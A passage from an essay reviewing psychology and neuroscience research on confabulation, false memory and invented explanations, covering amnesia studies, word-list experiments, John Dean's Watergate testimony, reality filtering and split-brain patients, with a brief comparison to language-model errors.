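One of the five patients, P01, imagined scenes normally despite severe amnesia. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* (Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis, 2010) describes a second such person, Jon, whose amnesia dates from childhood. Both men had lost about half the volume of each hippocampus, and both showed activity in what remained. They may therefore have enough working tissue to imagine but not to remember. If so, both abilities depend on the hippocampus, but a person can lose memory and keep imagination.

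Squire, van der Horst and colleagues (2010), in *Role of the hippocampus in remembering the past and imagining the future*, tested five patients with damage to the hippocampus and one with much larger damage around it. The patients recalled the distant past normally and had trouble with the recent past, but they imagined events in the near future as well as healthy people did. The researchers inferred that imagining the future does not depend on the hippocampus.

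The two groups have not settled this. They tested patients with different amounts of damage. The amount of help from the interviewer probably matters too, since some patients do much better with repeated prompting. Some also struggle to return to their account after a digression, which suggests that they forget what they were saying. Hassabis and colleagues tried to prevent this with a reminder card and checked that patients still knew the task.

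Elizabeth Race, Margaret Keane and Mieke Verfaellie (2011) asked whether patients with amnesia had lost the ability to imagine or the ability to put an account together. They had the patients describe past events, imagine future ones and tell stories about pictures. The patients gave few details about the past or the future, but their picture stories were as detailed as those of healthy people. This suggests that they could still narrate when pictures supplied the material.

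A story can be detailed without being coherent, however, and in later work by the same researchers the patients' picture stories were not very coherent. In *Narrative construction is intact in episodic amnesia*, Keven, Kurczek and colleagues suspected that a single picture does not contain enough to make a story, so they used a wordless version of a 24-page children's book in which a boy and his dog search for an escaped frog. Four people with amnesia and eleven healthy people looked through the book and then told the story as if to a child.

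The researchers checked each story against a list of 30 events, and nobody in either group included anything false. The people with amnesia linked events to earlier ones about as well as the healthy people did. They did worse on only one measure of coherence, how often they mentioned that the boy was still searching. Two of the four people with amnesia accounted for that difference. The other two matched the healthy group on every measure, although they could hardly recall events from their own lives.

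The study had only four patients, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. The book also leaves few gaps, so the results are little evidence of what these people would do if half the pages were missing. But the patients could connect events without adding false ones, which separates two abilities that premise 4 combines, connecting events and supplying missing ones.

Some ability to invent also survives this kind of damage. Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, asked patients how events might have turned out differently. The patients could change the order of events, add new elements and produce plausible alternatives about as well as healthy people, with only a subtle difference. This task gave patients an episode to start from, but the one Hassabis and colleagues used, imagining a beach, did not.

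Even if Hassabis and colleagues are right about the hippocampus, their patients lost their imagination because disease had damaged the process that produces scenes, not because someone had reduced their errors. This is evidence about producing less content of every kind, not about a person who imagines as freely as before and becomes more careful about what to assert.

### Errors from a healthy memory

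According to the fourth step of the hypothesis, a working memory makes errors because it is flexible. Psychologists usually study such errors with word lists. Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott made the method popular in 1995, when they revived an experiment that James Deese had published in 1959. People hear a list of words that all relate to a word not on the list. One list in *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults* begins "note, sound, piano, sing, radio, band", and the missing word is "music".

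In Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, students wrote down the words they remembered after each list and were told not to guess. They still wrote down the missing word for 40% of the lists. In the second experiment, which used longer lists, the figure was 55%. On a later recognition test for those lists, the students claimed to have heard 81% of the missing words, compared with 79% of the words they had heard. When asked whether they remembered hearing a word or only knew that it must have been there, they said they remembered hearing 58% of the missing words, almost the same percentage as for the real ones.

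This counts against the idea that people can simply notice when they are making something up. The students believed they remembered hearing someone read out "music". One explanation is that words like "piano" and "sing" make a person think of "music", and the person later mistakes the thought for something heard. Bower, Black and Turner had explained false memories of routine actions in a similar way. A rival explanation is that people store the general meaning of the list separately from the exact words, and the meaning lasts longer.

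But the experimenters chose these lists because they produce errors, so 81% is not an estimate of how often people misremember their lives. People can also come up with "music" through ordinary associations between words, without combining two events. The word-list results therefore show that healthy people make sincere errors, but not that the errors come from the process people use to imagine.

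In *Adaptive false memory*, Dewhurst, Anderson and colleagues (2016) had people rate words for relevance to a future event, relevance to a past event, or pleasantness, and then gave them an unexpected memory test. All the groups recalled about the same number of real words, but those who had thought about the future falsely recalled more words that had not been on the lists. This fits the hypothesis that memory errors come with the ability to imagine. However, on a recognition test, the effect disappeared when the researchers mixed up the words from different lists.

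In 2017, Alexis Carpenter and Schacter published a closer test. Participants studied pairs of everyday scenes that shared one element. For example, one scene might show a man holding a toy in a room with a white sofa, and the other a boy holding the same toy in a room with a brown sofa. The researchers later asked which people were connected through an object, a question participants could answer only by combining the two scenes. They also asked about details such as the sofa.

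In all four experiments, people who had correctly connected the man and the boy were more likely to remember the wrong sofa in the room than people who had failed to connect them. This happened only when they were asked about the connection before they were asked about the sofa.

This is the best evidence for the fourth step, since a correct inference and a false memory seem to result from the same act of recalling two events together. The order of the questions is just as important for premise 3. The extra errors appeared after people had connected the events, and asking about the details first avoided them, so merely having a memory that can make such connections did not cause the errors. An interviewer could therefore ask a witness what was in each room before asking how the people in them knew each other. The witness could still draw the right conclusion afterwards.

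### Whether inventive people misremember more

If false memories are a side effect of flexible thinking, people who are good at flexible thinking should have more of them. In 2021 Preston Thakral, Schacter and colleagues reported such a link between false memory and divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas, such as unusual uses for a brick. *Semantic and episodic processes differently predict false memories in the DRM task* cites earlier research that linked false memories with convergent thinking, the ability to find a single right answer, but not with divergent thinking.

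Researchers often test convergent thinking by giving people three words and asking for a fourth that goes with all of them. A word list built around "music" is almost the same puzzle, so people who are good at such puzzles may think of "music" more readily. This would explain the link without involving episodic memory. *False memory susceptibility is correlated with categorisation ability in humans* raises the possibility that false memories might be an unavoidable by-product of linking separate memories. The same caution applies to its finding, because a word list invites people to do something close to sorting items into categories.

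Evidence from brain damage provides some further support. *Examining memory specificity and generalization contributions to false recall in DRM paradigm* reports research by Warren and colleagues in which patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, falsely recalled fewer words missing from the list than healthy people did. Such patients are also worse at generalising from what they have learned. They seem to make fewer errors because they generalise less from the list, as a defender of premise 4 would expect. But the same paper suggests that the errors Carpenter and Schacter found may not arise in the same way as lasting differences between people in false recall. If so, evidence about one kind of error may not apply to the other.

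Other findings are hard to fit into a simple trade of accuracy for ability. People with better working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, have fewer false memories. People who enjoy effortful thinking have more, but *Intuitive thinking predicts false memory formation* found that nudging people towards quick, intuitive thinking also made them falsely recall more words. The authors think intuitive thinking made people worse at holding back words that came strongly to mind. Young children typically do not show the word-list effect at all, although they readily make up stories. This suggests that the error depends on a large store of associated words, which children don't need to make up stories.

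Even a firm correlation between inventiveness and memory errors would leave premise 3 in doubt. Tall people hit their heads on door frames more often than short people, but they can learn to duck, and inventive people might likewise learn to make fewer memory errors. To show that the errors are unavoidable, researchers would have to show that inventive people cannot reduce them without becoming less inventive.

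### John Dean and Geoffrey Hinton

Remembering a word list is very different from telling a story under pressure. The American psychologist Ulric Neisser examined a better case in "John Dean's Memory" (1981). Dean had been President Nixon's lawyer, and in June 1973 he told the Senate committee investigating Watergate about dozens of conversations at the White House. His 245-page opening statement was so detailed that some reporters called him a human tape recorder. It then emerged that Nixon had secretly recorded his conversations, so Neisser could compare Dean's testimony about two of the meetings with the transcripts.

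Almost nothing Dean reported about the first meeting, on 15 September 1972, was accurate as an account of what people said. He testified that Nixon opened by telling him that Bob Haldeman, the chief of staff, had kept him informed of Dean's work, and that Nixon praised him for it. Dean also recalled replying that he could not take the credit. On the tape, Nixon does not open this way and Dean gives no such reply. Dean remembered the meeting of 21 March 1973 more accurately, especially a warning to Nixon that he had prepared in advance. But he placed a discussion of paying a million dollars in hush money in an earlier meeting.

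Neisser nevertheless thought that Dean had told the truth about what mattered. Nixon did know about the cover-up and did approve of Dean's part in it. Neisser argued that a conversation Dean seemed to remember could stand for a series of conversations, and he coined the word "repisodic" for such memories. He also thought that vanity had affected Dean's memory, since Dean gave himself a more central role than he has on the tapes.

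Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, often uses this case in talks about AI. He argues that brains and language models both store what they have learned as the strengths of many connections, rather than as a file of past events they can look up, and have to generate a memory afresh each time. Sometimes the details are plausible but wrong, as Dean's were. Hinton therefore prefers to say that language models confabulate, and in 2023 he told *MIT Technology Review* that "confabulation is a signature of human memory". He added that people usually confabulate more or less correctly, but the models still need practice.

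The comparison with Dean works for some errors. When GPT-4 completed Keith Downing's title, it put real material in the wrong place, as Dean did with the million dollars. The comparison works less well for Adam Kalai's three birthdays, because Dean could draw on many real conversations with Nixon and the chatbot apparently had nothing similar. So Dean's case makes it less surprising that a system without stored recordings gets details wrong, but it does not show that such a system has to answer when it has almost no relevant information.

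Dean could also have claimed less. He told the senators that his mind was not a tape recorder but that it did take in the message, which was a fair description of his memory. He could have limited his testimony to the message too, by saying of the President, "He made it clear that he was pleased with my work." That would have conveyed what Dean knew without inventing an opening speech. But it would have been less impressive testimony, and people believed him partly because of the detail.

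### What counts as confabulation

Whether Dean confabulated depends partly on what remembering is. Bernecker's view, that a genuine memory depends on what the mind stored at the time, is one of the causal theories of memory. *Remembering the Personal Past* explains that, on these theories, the stored trace distinguishes remembering from imagining the past or relearning about it from someone else.

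According to *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, the philosopher Sarah Robins uses this idea to separate confabulation from misremembering. Her example of confabulation is the "lost in the mall" experiment, in which researchers led some adults to remember getting lost in a shopping centre as children. This had never happened, so they could not have retained anything from it. She classes the false recall of a word such as "music", the most famous laboratory evidence of false memory, as misremembering rather than confabulation. People make this error only because they have retained a good deal about the list, since someone who had forgotten "piano" and "sing" would have no reason to think of "music".

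Kourken Michaelian, who defends the simulation theory of memory, denies that remembering an event requires a trace of it. In his view, to remember is to imagine an event from one's past through a reliable process. Suppose a woman has lost every trace of her fifth birthday party, but builds an accurate picture of it from other things she knows about her childhood. A causal theorist would deny that she remembers the party, but Michaelian can say that she does if she forms such pictures by a process that is usually accurate.

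He therefore defines confabulation differently, as the product of an unreliable memory process, even when the memory happens to be true. Henry confabulates when he says he has been married for four months, because brain damage has made his memory unreliable. When a reliable process makes an error, as when a healthy person recalls the wrong sofa, the result is misremembering.

Michaelian's theory makes remembering a kind of imagining, but it counts against the claim that all memory is confabulation. If healthy people imagine their past reliably, then by his definition they are not confabulating, however much of it they construct. Michaelian would use the word "remembering" for what Hinton calls confabulating "more or less correctly".

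Dean's testimony is a problem for each theory. Michaelian needs to specify what a memory must be reliable about, because Dean was reliable about who took part in the cover-up but not about who said what. Causal theorists need to specify how much of a memory must come from the event it is about, because Dean's account of the September meeting came partly from that meeting but perhaps as much from other meetings. On Robins's view, Dean probably misremembered the meeting, but the modest reply he wrongly claimed to have given looks more like confabulation. This supports judging an account claim by claim, because a narrator can remember a meeting but confabulate something said at it.

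### Whether people can catch these errors

A shared process for remembering and imagining need not make memory errors unavoidable, because its products carry some clues to where they came from. In 2004 Arnaud D'Argembeau and Martial Van der Linden found that people's memories of past events contained more sensory detail and a clearer setting than the future events they imagined. This difference is only an average, and an unusually vivid fantasy could pass for a memory, but monitoring can use the difference to help tell the two apart.

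In 2001 McDermott and Jason Watson varied how long each word of a list stayed on a screen. As the time rose from a fiftieth of a second to a quarter of a second, people more often falsely recalled a related word that was not on the list. At still longer times they made this error less often, even as they recalled more of the real words. This would not happen if people always had to give up accuracy to gain ability. The longer look probably gave people a better record of each word, which they could use to reject a word that had only come to mind.

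Warnings help less. Roediger and McDermott reported in 1998 that people who knew about the trick and took the test immediately still accepted many of the missing words. They were trying to avoid the error but lacked the information to do it. People who retold Bartlett's folk tale after a week seem to have had the same difficulty.

Other studies concern inferences that people misremember as sentences they read. Someone who reads that a karate champion hit a cinder block, for example, may later remember reading that it broke. *Adaptive false memory* linked imagining the future to more false memories, but *Imagination Reduces False Memories for Everyday Action Sentences* reports that imagination made errors of this sort less common. Perhaps a mental picture of the blow gives people something specific to compare with the test sentence. Maraver, Lapa and colleagues (2022), in *Can we learn from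 errors?*, found that people could correct such false memories if they tried to recall the sentence and then received feedback. Trying to recall it also improved their memory for the real sentences.

Philosophers who defend the value of these errors often make a weaker claim than premise 3. *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs* argues that the mechanisms behind false memory beliefs can bring benefits for knowledge. That may well be true of the mechanism that connects the man and the boy through the toy. But the benefit there is the correct connection. The error about the sofa's colour contributes nothing to it, since someone who later learns the right colour still keeps the connection.

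The evidence so far suggests that people can reduce their tendency to make memory errors, but not eliminate it. The evidence that they can do so without impairing their imagination is weaker, because recall tests show only that people remembered as much as before. A better experiment would train some people to make fewer false memory claims, then ask everyone to invent stories, which judges would rate without knowing who had been trained.

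## Why some people with memory loss confabulate and others say they do not remember

Many people with severe amnesia do not confabulate, so gaps in memory are not enough to cause it. When asked what they did yesterday, these people say they can't remember. Other patients, who do no better on memory tests, describe a day at the office that never took place. It matters what the first group can do that the second cannot, because Premise 3 is that nothing can keep invented content from passing as fact.

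There are few reliable figures for the size of either group. Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, studied 16 patients with severe amnesia in a Swiss rehabilitation unit. Six sometimes acted on things they had made up, but the researchers had selected patients with equally poor recall, so six in 16 is not an estimate for amnesia in general. Confabulation of this kind most often follows damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Even among people with the typical damage, only a minority lose their sense of reality for long, according to Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* also reports that confabulation is rarer in Alzheimer's disease than in frontotemporal dementia, which affects the front and sides of the brain.

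### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

One of the 16 patients was a 58-year-old woman who had bled into the space around her brain. She got up one morning, packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse, explaining that she had to look after her little boy, who had not been fed. All her children were adults. Yet she did not confabulate in memory tests. When the examiners asked her to recall a list of words, she was usually astonished to hear that she had learned such a list.

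Another patient, a woman of 42, had a head injury after a car hit her. When she tried to recall a list of words, she added 37 that were not on it, while healthy people add about one. Most of her extra words came from other tests, some of them several days old. But she knew where she was, and she never confabulated in conversation.

Schnider and colleagues counted patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they had acted on a false idea, as the first woman did. They measured provoked confabulation by counting false words. Patients who did more of one did not reliably do more of the other, so the researchers concluded that the two are separate disorders rather than mild and severe forms of the same one.

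However, false words in a list are a narrow measure of provoked confabulation. Henry made up a story in answer to a question when he said that he had adopted four children in four months. Schnider later classed such answers separately as momentary confabulations, which are the most commonly reported kind. He also distinguished fantastic confabulations, which are rare and make no sense. These distinctions limit how widely the evidence applies, because the best experiments study patients who act on their false ideas, and most patients who confabulate in conversation do not have the same fault.

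### Whether confabulators are filling gaps

The oldest explanation is that patients make things up to fill gaps in memory, perhaps to avoid embarrassment. Schnider and colleagues tested this by asking 15 questions that no one could answer from memory because they were about things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "Where is Premont?" Spontaneous confabulators answered 3.2 of these questions on average, compared with 1.1 for other patients with amnesia and 0.8 for healthy people. The differences were not statistically significant, and nine of the 15 patients tested answered none of the questions.

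Only five spontaneous confabulators took the test, so the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. The questions were also about general knowledge, and someone who admits they have never heard of Princess Lolita might still make up an answer about last weekend. But two of the five answered none of the invented questions, which shows that someone can confabulate severely and still say "I don't know".

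The review *Confabulations (II)* calls gap-filling models outdated, but Schnider thinks a wish to fill gaps probably explains some momentary confabulations. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* reports that Fotopoulou and colleagues found confabulations tend to be more pleasant than the truth, and proposed that patients' wishes bias what they recall.

One result from the 16 patients gives some support to premise 4. Those who added more false words also recalled more of the real ones, and they did better when asked to produce as many words as they could. Schnider and colleagues suggest that these patients search a poor memory widely, which brings up more real words but also more false ones. If so, a patient who searched less to avoid adding false words would also remember fewer real ones.

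But the researchers noticed a problem with treating good memory as the cause of the false words. Healthy people search their memories far better than any of these patients, yet they produce very few false words. So recall and error may rise together among people with badly damaged memories, even though people with undamaged memories recall more and make fewer errors.

### What might go wrong in the confabulating patients

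Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out the best-known theory of monitoring in "Source Monitoring" (1993). They argued that people infer the source of a memory from its qualities, because memories carry no label saying where they came from. Rich sensory detail suggests a real event, while traces of the effort of imagining suggest an imagined one. People usually make these judgements quickly and without noticing. Sometimes they reason more slowly, as when someone remembers seeing a friend at a party but then recalls that the friend was abroad that month.

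Confabulators are often bad at saying where a memory came from, but so are many patients who do not confabulate. If confabulation were a failure of source monitoring, confabulators should be worse at this than other patients. Schnider (2003) also objects that the theory does not explain why some patients are so convinced of false beliefs about their present situation. A patient in Berne agreed that the view from the window did not look like Bordeaux, but still said, "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!"

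Schnider's own explanation is about whether a memory relates to the present, rather than where it came from. He thinks the brain checks each thought that comes to mind, and the orbitofrontal cortex signals when the thought does not relate to what is going on now. He calls this reality filtering. The woman with the suitcase really did once have a small boy to feed, but without the filter, the old memory felt like a current duty.

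To test this, Schnider and colleagues showed patients a long series of pictures, with some repeated, and asked them to point out the repeats. An hour later they showed the same pictures in a new order, with different ones repeated, and told the patients to forget the first round and report only repeats within the second. Every picture now looked familiar, so patients could no longer rely on familiarity to identify repeats. All five spontaneous confabulators who took the test increased their false claims of a repeat in the second round by more than any other patient or healthy person did. As a group, they had done about as well as the other patients in the first round, so they had not simply stored less.

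Two explanations remained: new experiences might leave traces too faint to displace old memories, or patients might fail to suppress old memories once something calls them up. *Spontaneous confabulators fail to suppress currently irrelevant memory traces* (Schnider and Ptak, 1999) compared six spontaneous confabulators with 12 patients who had similar amnesia, over four rounds separated by breaks of one, five and 30 minutes. Faint new traces would make confabulators miss repeats, while a failure to suppress old memories would make them report more false repeats each round. Their false reports did increase from round to round. Relias Media's *A Mechanism of Confabulation Revealed* says patients who confabulate may be activating too many memories rather than too few.

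Schnider's later work with healthy people suggests the check is very fast. Their brains respond differently to a picture from an earlier round after 200 to 300 milliseconds, while signs of recognition appear at 400 to 600. This would explain why arguing with the patients has so little effect. In another experiment, healthy people made more false claims after taking L-DOPA, which the brain turns into the chemical messenger dopamine, than after taking a drug that blocks dopamine. Schnider thinks the filter also marks a passing thought as a fantasy when the brain stores it, so people know the next day that they only imagined it. If he is right, invented content is marked, contrary to premise 3. But he measured responses to pictures and words, and it is a hypothesis that the same applies to a whole imagined episode.

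Morris Moscovitch and Asaf Gilboa defend a broader view, the strategic retrieval account. *Strategic retrieval, confabulations, and delusions* (2009) holds that patients confabulate only when several processes fail together. One is a rapid "feeling of rightness" about whatever has come to mind. Another is a slower, conscious check of the memory against other things the person knows. A third governs whether the person acts on the memory. The account predicts that confabulation should go beyond confusion about the present, and should also affect facts unrelated to the patient's own life.

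Both predictions have some support. Moscovitch and Brenda Melo reported in 1997 that confabulating patients made things up about historical events as well as about themselves. In "Mechanisms of spontaneous confabulations" (2006), Gilboa, Moscovitch and colleagues studied a small group of patients who had each had a burst aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) near the front of the brain. Mixing up earlier and later rounds of pictures did not reliably distinguish patients who confabulated from those who did not. The confabulators also had trouble rejecting pictures that closely resembled ones they had seen. When they retold fairy tales and Bible stories, they added details that did not belong.

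Schnider replies that his test works when researchers compare patients with equally severe amnesia, and may predict little in a group chosen for having the same disease. He also found that the brain responds differently to a similar picture than to one from an earlier round. Both faults could contribute to confabulation in some patients. The fairy tale results matter most for storytelling, because these patients could still tell a story but could no longer keep to the one they meant to tell.

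Henry may have had a working editor but a faulty feeling of rightness. Moscovitch (1989) printed a longer version of what appears to be the same conversation. When asked whether his account sounded a little strange, the patient laughed and agreed, but he still believed that he had been married for four months.

The last of the four accounts comes from Gianfranco Dalla Barba, who thinks that confabulators have a distorted sense of their own past, present and future, and that they mistake things they did repeatedly for a single event. A patient in hospital who is asked about yesterday says that he went to work, because he used to go every day. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes a woman of 67 who said that her illness had begun with a sore throat that kept her away from school, and that her mother had called the doctor. In one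 experiment from Dalla Barba's group, patients saw some items once and others four times. Confabulators tended to mistake the repeated items for ones they had seen only once, but other patients with amnesia did not.

This account explains why most confabulations are ordinary. It explains MG's imaginary friend at the hospital less well, because that was not a habit. Dalla Barba and Valentina La Corte suggest that when no habit fits, the patient's brain chooses the most plausible explanation available. Their view also predicts that general knowledge mostly survives, but *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes a patient, AB, who confabulated about general facts as well as her own life. She also had cancer, which may have made her confabulation worse.

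### Two reasons for saying "I don't remember"

A patient who says she doesn't remember may have nothing come to mind, or she may reject what does. Only the second case, where she produces content but asserts less of it, is evidence against premise 3.

Dalla Barba and La Corte make the stronger claim that nobody whose hippocampus is completely destroyed on both sides confabulates, because these patients have lost the sense of a personal past altogether. They cite a review of 79 confabulating patients, none of whom had damage there. Schnider disagrees, and points to a young lawyer with an inflamed brain who kept searching for her files because she thought she was due in court. Dalla Barba and La Corte answer that her right hippocampus was only mildly inflamed. If they are right, some patients say they do not remember because they have lost the process that would supply an answer, like the patients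 who could hardly imagine a beach, and this is what a defender of premise 4 would expect.

But it can't be the whole explanation. Most of the patients with amnesia who did not confabulate had stored something from Schnider's first round of pictures, so pictures in the second round looked familiar because of the first. They still mistook these pictures for repeats within the second round no more often than healthy people did. They had the misleading memory and did not act on it, which is monitoring in the sense premise 3 denies. Rejecting a picture is much easier than holding back a story about one's day, but the result is at least the right kind of evidence.

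### Patients who stop confabulating

Almost all patients who lose their sense of reality after orbitofrontal damage regain it, though some take many months. Schnider's group followed eight such patients over five years. Those who stopped confabulating also began to perform normally in the second round of pictures, while those who went on confabulating kept failing it. Scores on other tests of memory, and of skills such as planning and self-control, did not match the patients' recovery as closely.

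These patients come closest to a direct test of premise 4, since each narrated first with a fault in monitoring and then without it. If confabulation and narrative ability were the same thing, the patients should have become worse storytellers as they recovered. Schnider's reviews include no measure of storytelling, so they do not show whether this happened. Before-and-after scores would not have settled the matter either, because a healing brain may improve in many ways at once, which could hide a small loss in storytelling ability.

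Treatment provides slightly better evidence. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* reports a trial in which therapists gave patients short pieces of material to learn, had them recall it immediately and again later, and told them which answers were right and wrong. The patients confabulated less and gave more correct answers, so they did not become more accurate merely by saying less. But the material was simple, and giving more correct answers does not show that the patients could tell better stories.

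### Healthy people who may decline to answer

In healthy people, researchers can compare what comes to mind with what a person chooses to say. Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith did this in "Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy" (1996), using general-knowledge questions. Under forced report, participants had to answer every question, guessing if necessary. Under free report, they could skip questions, and they won money for right answers and lost it for wrong ones.

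Koriat and Goldsmith explain free report in three steps. An answer comes to mind, the person judges how likely it is to be right, and they give it only if that likelihood is above a threshold. The threshold depends on how serious the consequences of an error would be.

Suppose a witness to a robbery is asked ten questions and thinks of an answer to each. He is nearly certain of five, and all five are right. He is fairly confident of two, and one is right. The other three are guesses, and one is right.

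| What he reports | Answers given | Right answers | Share of his answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (forced report) | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| All but the guesses (free report, small cost for errors) | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| Only what he is nearly certain of (free report, large cost for errors) | 5 | 5 | 100% |

He becomes more accurate but loses two of his seven right answers. The second step matters because it would not help him to leave out answers if his confidence had no connection with the truth. Leaving out three would then remove two right ones on average, and he would give fewer answers with about 70% of them still right.

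Koriat and Goldsmith found that, with ordinary questions, people gave the answers they were confident in and withheld the others. This made them more accurate than when they had to answer every question, especially when the penalty for errors was higher, but they also withheld some correct answers. When questions were chosen to mislead, people were often confident in wrong answers, and being allowed to skip questions improved their accuracy much less. Someone who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia has no reason to stay silent. Spontaneous confabulators seem to be in this position about much of their daily lives, free to say that they don't know but unable to tell when they should.

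Premise 4 is affected because people could still produce the answers they withheld. The same people answered the same questions both ways, so the researchers knew what came to mind when they had to guess. Under free report, when they could decline to answer, people could produce as much as before but asserted less of it. They left out some correct facts, which may make an account thinner. People can often avoid this loss by being less precise. For example, a witness who is unsure whether the robber was 34 or 38 can say that he was in his thirties.

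### When people have to make something up

Free report, in which people may decline to answer, depends on their knowing at the time which answers are guesses. In 1998, Jennifer Ackil and Maria Zaragoza studied what happens to that knowledge later. They showed children and college students a short film, then asked them questions, including some about events that never happened in it. One group had to answer every question, even if they had to make something up, while the other could decline.

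Psychologists call this forced confabulation, but at this stage the participants were only fabricating, because they knew they were guessing. A week later, a different interviewer told them that some of the earlier questions were about things not in the film. Even so, both students and children now confabulated, claiming to have seen some of what they had been made to invent. The children did so more often.

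People who are made to guess about something they watched can later remember the guess as something they saw. This effect does not depend on the film Ackil and Zaragoza used. In 2023 Paul Riesthuis and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of separate studies, of the laboratory research on it. In a 2001 experiment by Zaragoza and colleagues, people were more likely to remember a forced guess as something they had seen, and were more confident about it, if the interviewer had told them it was correct.

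In 2008, Quentin Chrobak and Zaragoza studied something closer to storytelling by making people invent whole events instead of single details. The participants resisted and clearly knew that they were making things up. Eight weeks later, when nobody was forcing them, they included the invented event in their accounts nearly half the time. In 2013, the two researchers found that people were more likely to come to believe an invention if it explained something they had seen in the film.

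This is some of the best evidence for a link between narrative and confabulation. It also resembles what happened to Bartlett's participants, whose private explanations of the folk tale later became part of the tale they recalled. An explanation ties the invention to real events, so recalling the events also brings back the invention. A defender of premise 3 can fairly argue that monitoring that works on the day may fail two months later, and that it fails most for the inventions that make the best story.

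But these people lost track of their inventions only after an interviewer had refused to let them say "I don't know". When people can decline to answer, many such inventions never enter their accounts. The people in the experiments also had to rely on memory alone to tell what they had seen from what they had made up, and memory for that difference fades. If a detective writes "guess" beside an answer, the note will still be there eight weeks later, however imaginative the witness is.

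Healthy monitoring therefore reduces fabrication in recall but does not eliminate it. This is enough to support the weak reading of premise 3, but not the stronger claim that slips increase with storytelling skill. No one has shown that the spontaneous confabulators are better narrators than the other patients. The clearest difference between the two groups is how often they mistake an old picture for a recent one.

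## Invented explanations of one's own actions

People tell stories about their reasons as well as their past. They can usually say why they chose a film or snapped at a colleague, but some psychologists say people often cannot observe what caused their own behaviour. This leads to a second version of the argument, in which a mind that can't observe the causes of its actions has to make up its reasons. And if people feel like one continuous person only because they keep supplying such reasons, they could not stop without losing that feeling.

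### The chicken and the shovel

Surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, in some people with severe epilepsy to stop seizures from spreading. After the operation, a picture flashed to the left of where the patient is looking reaches only the right hemisphere, and one flashed to the right reaches only the left, which controls speech in most people. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand.

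In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a teenage patient, P.S., who had had this operation. They showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked him why, he answered at once that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed. Gazzaniga explains in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998) that the left hemisphere, which was doing the talking, had no information about the snow. *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* points out that P.S. could have said "I don't know".

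He did the same in other tests. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes how the researchers flashed the words "stand up" to his right hemisphere. He stood, and when they asked why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch." *A tale of 2 halves* (Wolman, 2012) reports that Gazzaniga once showed a patient the word "smile" on one side and "face" on the other. The patient drew a smiling face and explained it by asking, "Who wants a sad face around?"

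Gazzaniga calls the process behind these answers the interpreter, and thinks everyone uses it to make sense of events. According to LeDoux and colleagues, the original idea was that people find it stressful when their body does something they did not start, and that a reason relieves the stress. On this view, such stories give people a sense of having one mind, although many separate brain processes produce their behaviour.

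Gazzaniga also has evidence that looking for explanations makes people less accurate. In one experiment, a light appeared at the top of a screen 80% of the time, in random order, and people had to guess where it would appear next. They looked for a pattern and were right only 68% of the time, the rate expected from guessing "top" on a random 80% of trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Rats tend to choose the top every time and are right 80% of the time. The right hemispheres of split-brain patients did the same. In memory tests, too, the right hemisphere was more accurate, while the left produced many false reports.

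This is close to what premise 4 predicts, since the half of the brain that tells stories also makes the errors. But the two halves differ in many other ways, including language. Scientific American also reports that the left hemisphere can work out the source of a memory from its context. If so, the side that invents explanations also does some of the monitoring, and the comparison can't show that a mind has to lose the ability to invent explanations to improve its monitoring.

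We should also be cautious about the evidence from these patients. Wolman counts fewer than a dozen who have taken part in this research, and de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, stress how much they differ from one another. Nearly all of them can compare some kinds of image across the two halves of their vision. Patients who said they saw "nothing" on the left may have meant they saw something they couldn't name. Patients also report feeling unchanged after the operation, and their two hands usually work together. De Haan and colleagues list several possible causes of this unity, such as the many deeper brain connections that the surgeon leaves intact. If those connections keep a patient's behaviour unified, he may not need invented explanations to feel like one person.

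### Stockings, detergent and two cords

P.S. was very unusual because surgery had cut off the part of his brain that talked from the part that had chosen the shovel. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that healthy people often know little more than he did about why they act as they do. In their best-known study, they asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered, and many gave the interviewer a worried look.

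In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Learning the pairs doubled the share of expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

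Nisbett and Wilson also describe an older experiment by Norman Maier, who hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie them together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When someone was stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging as a hint, and most people soon thought of tying a weight to a cord and using it as a pendulum. Fewer than a third said that the hint had helped. One psychology professor credited an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Maier also gave some people a useless hint before the good one, and all of them credited the useless hint and denied that the good one had helped.

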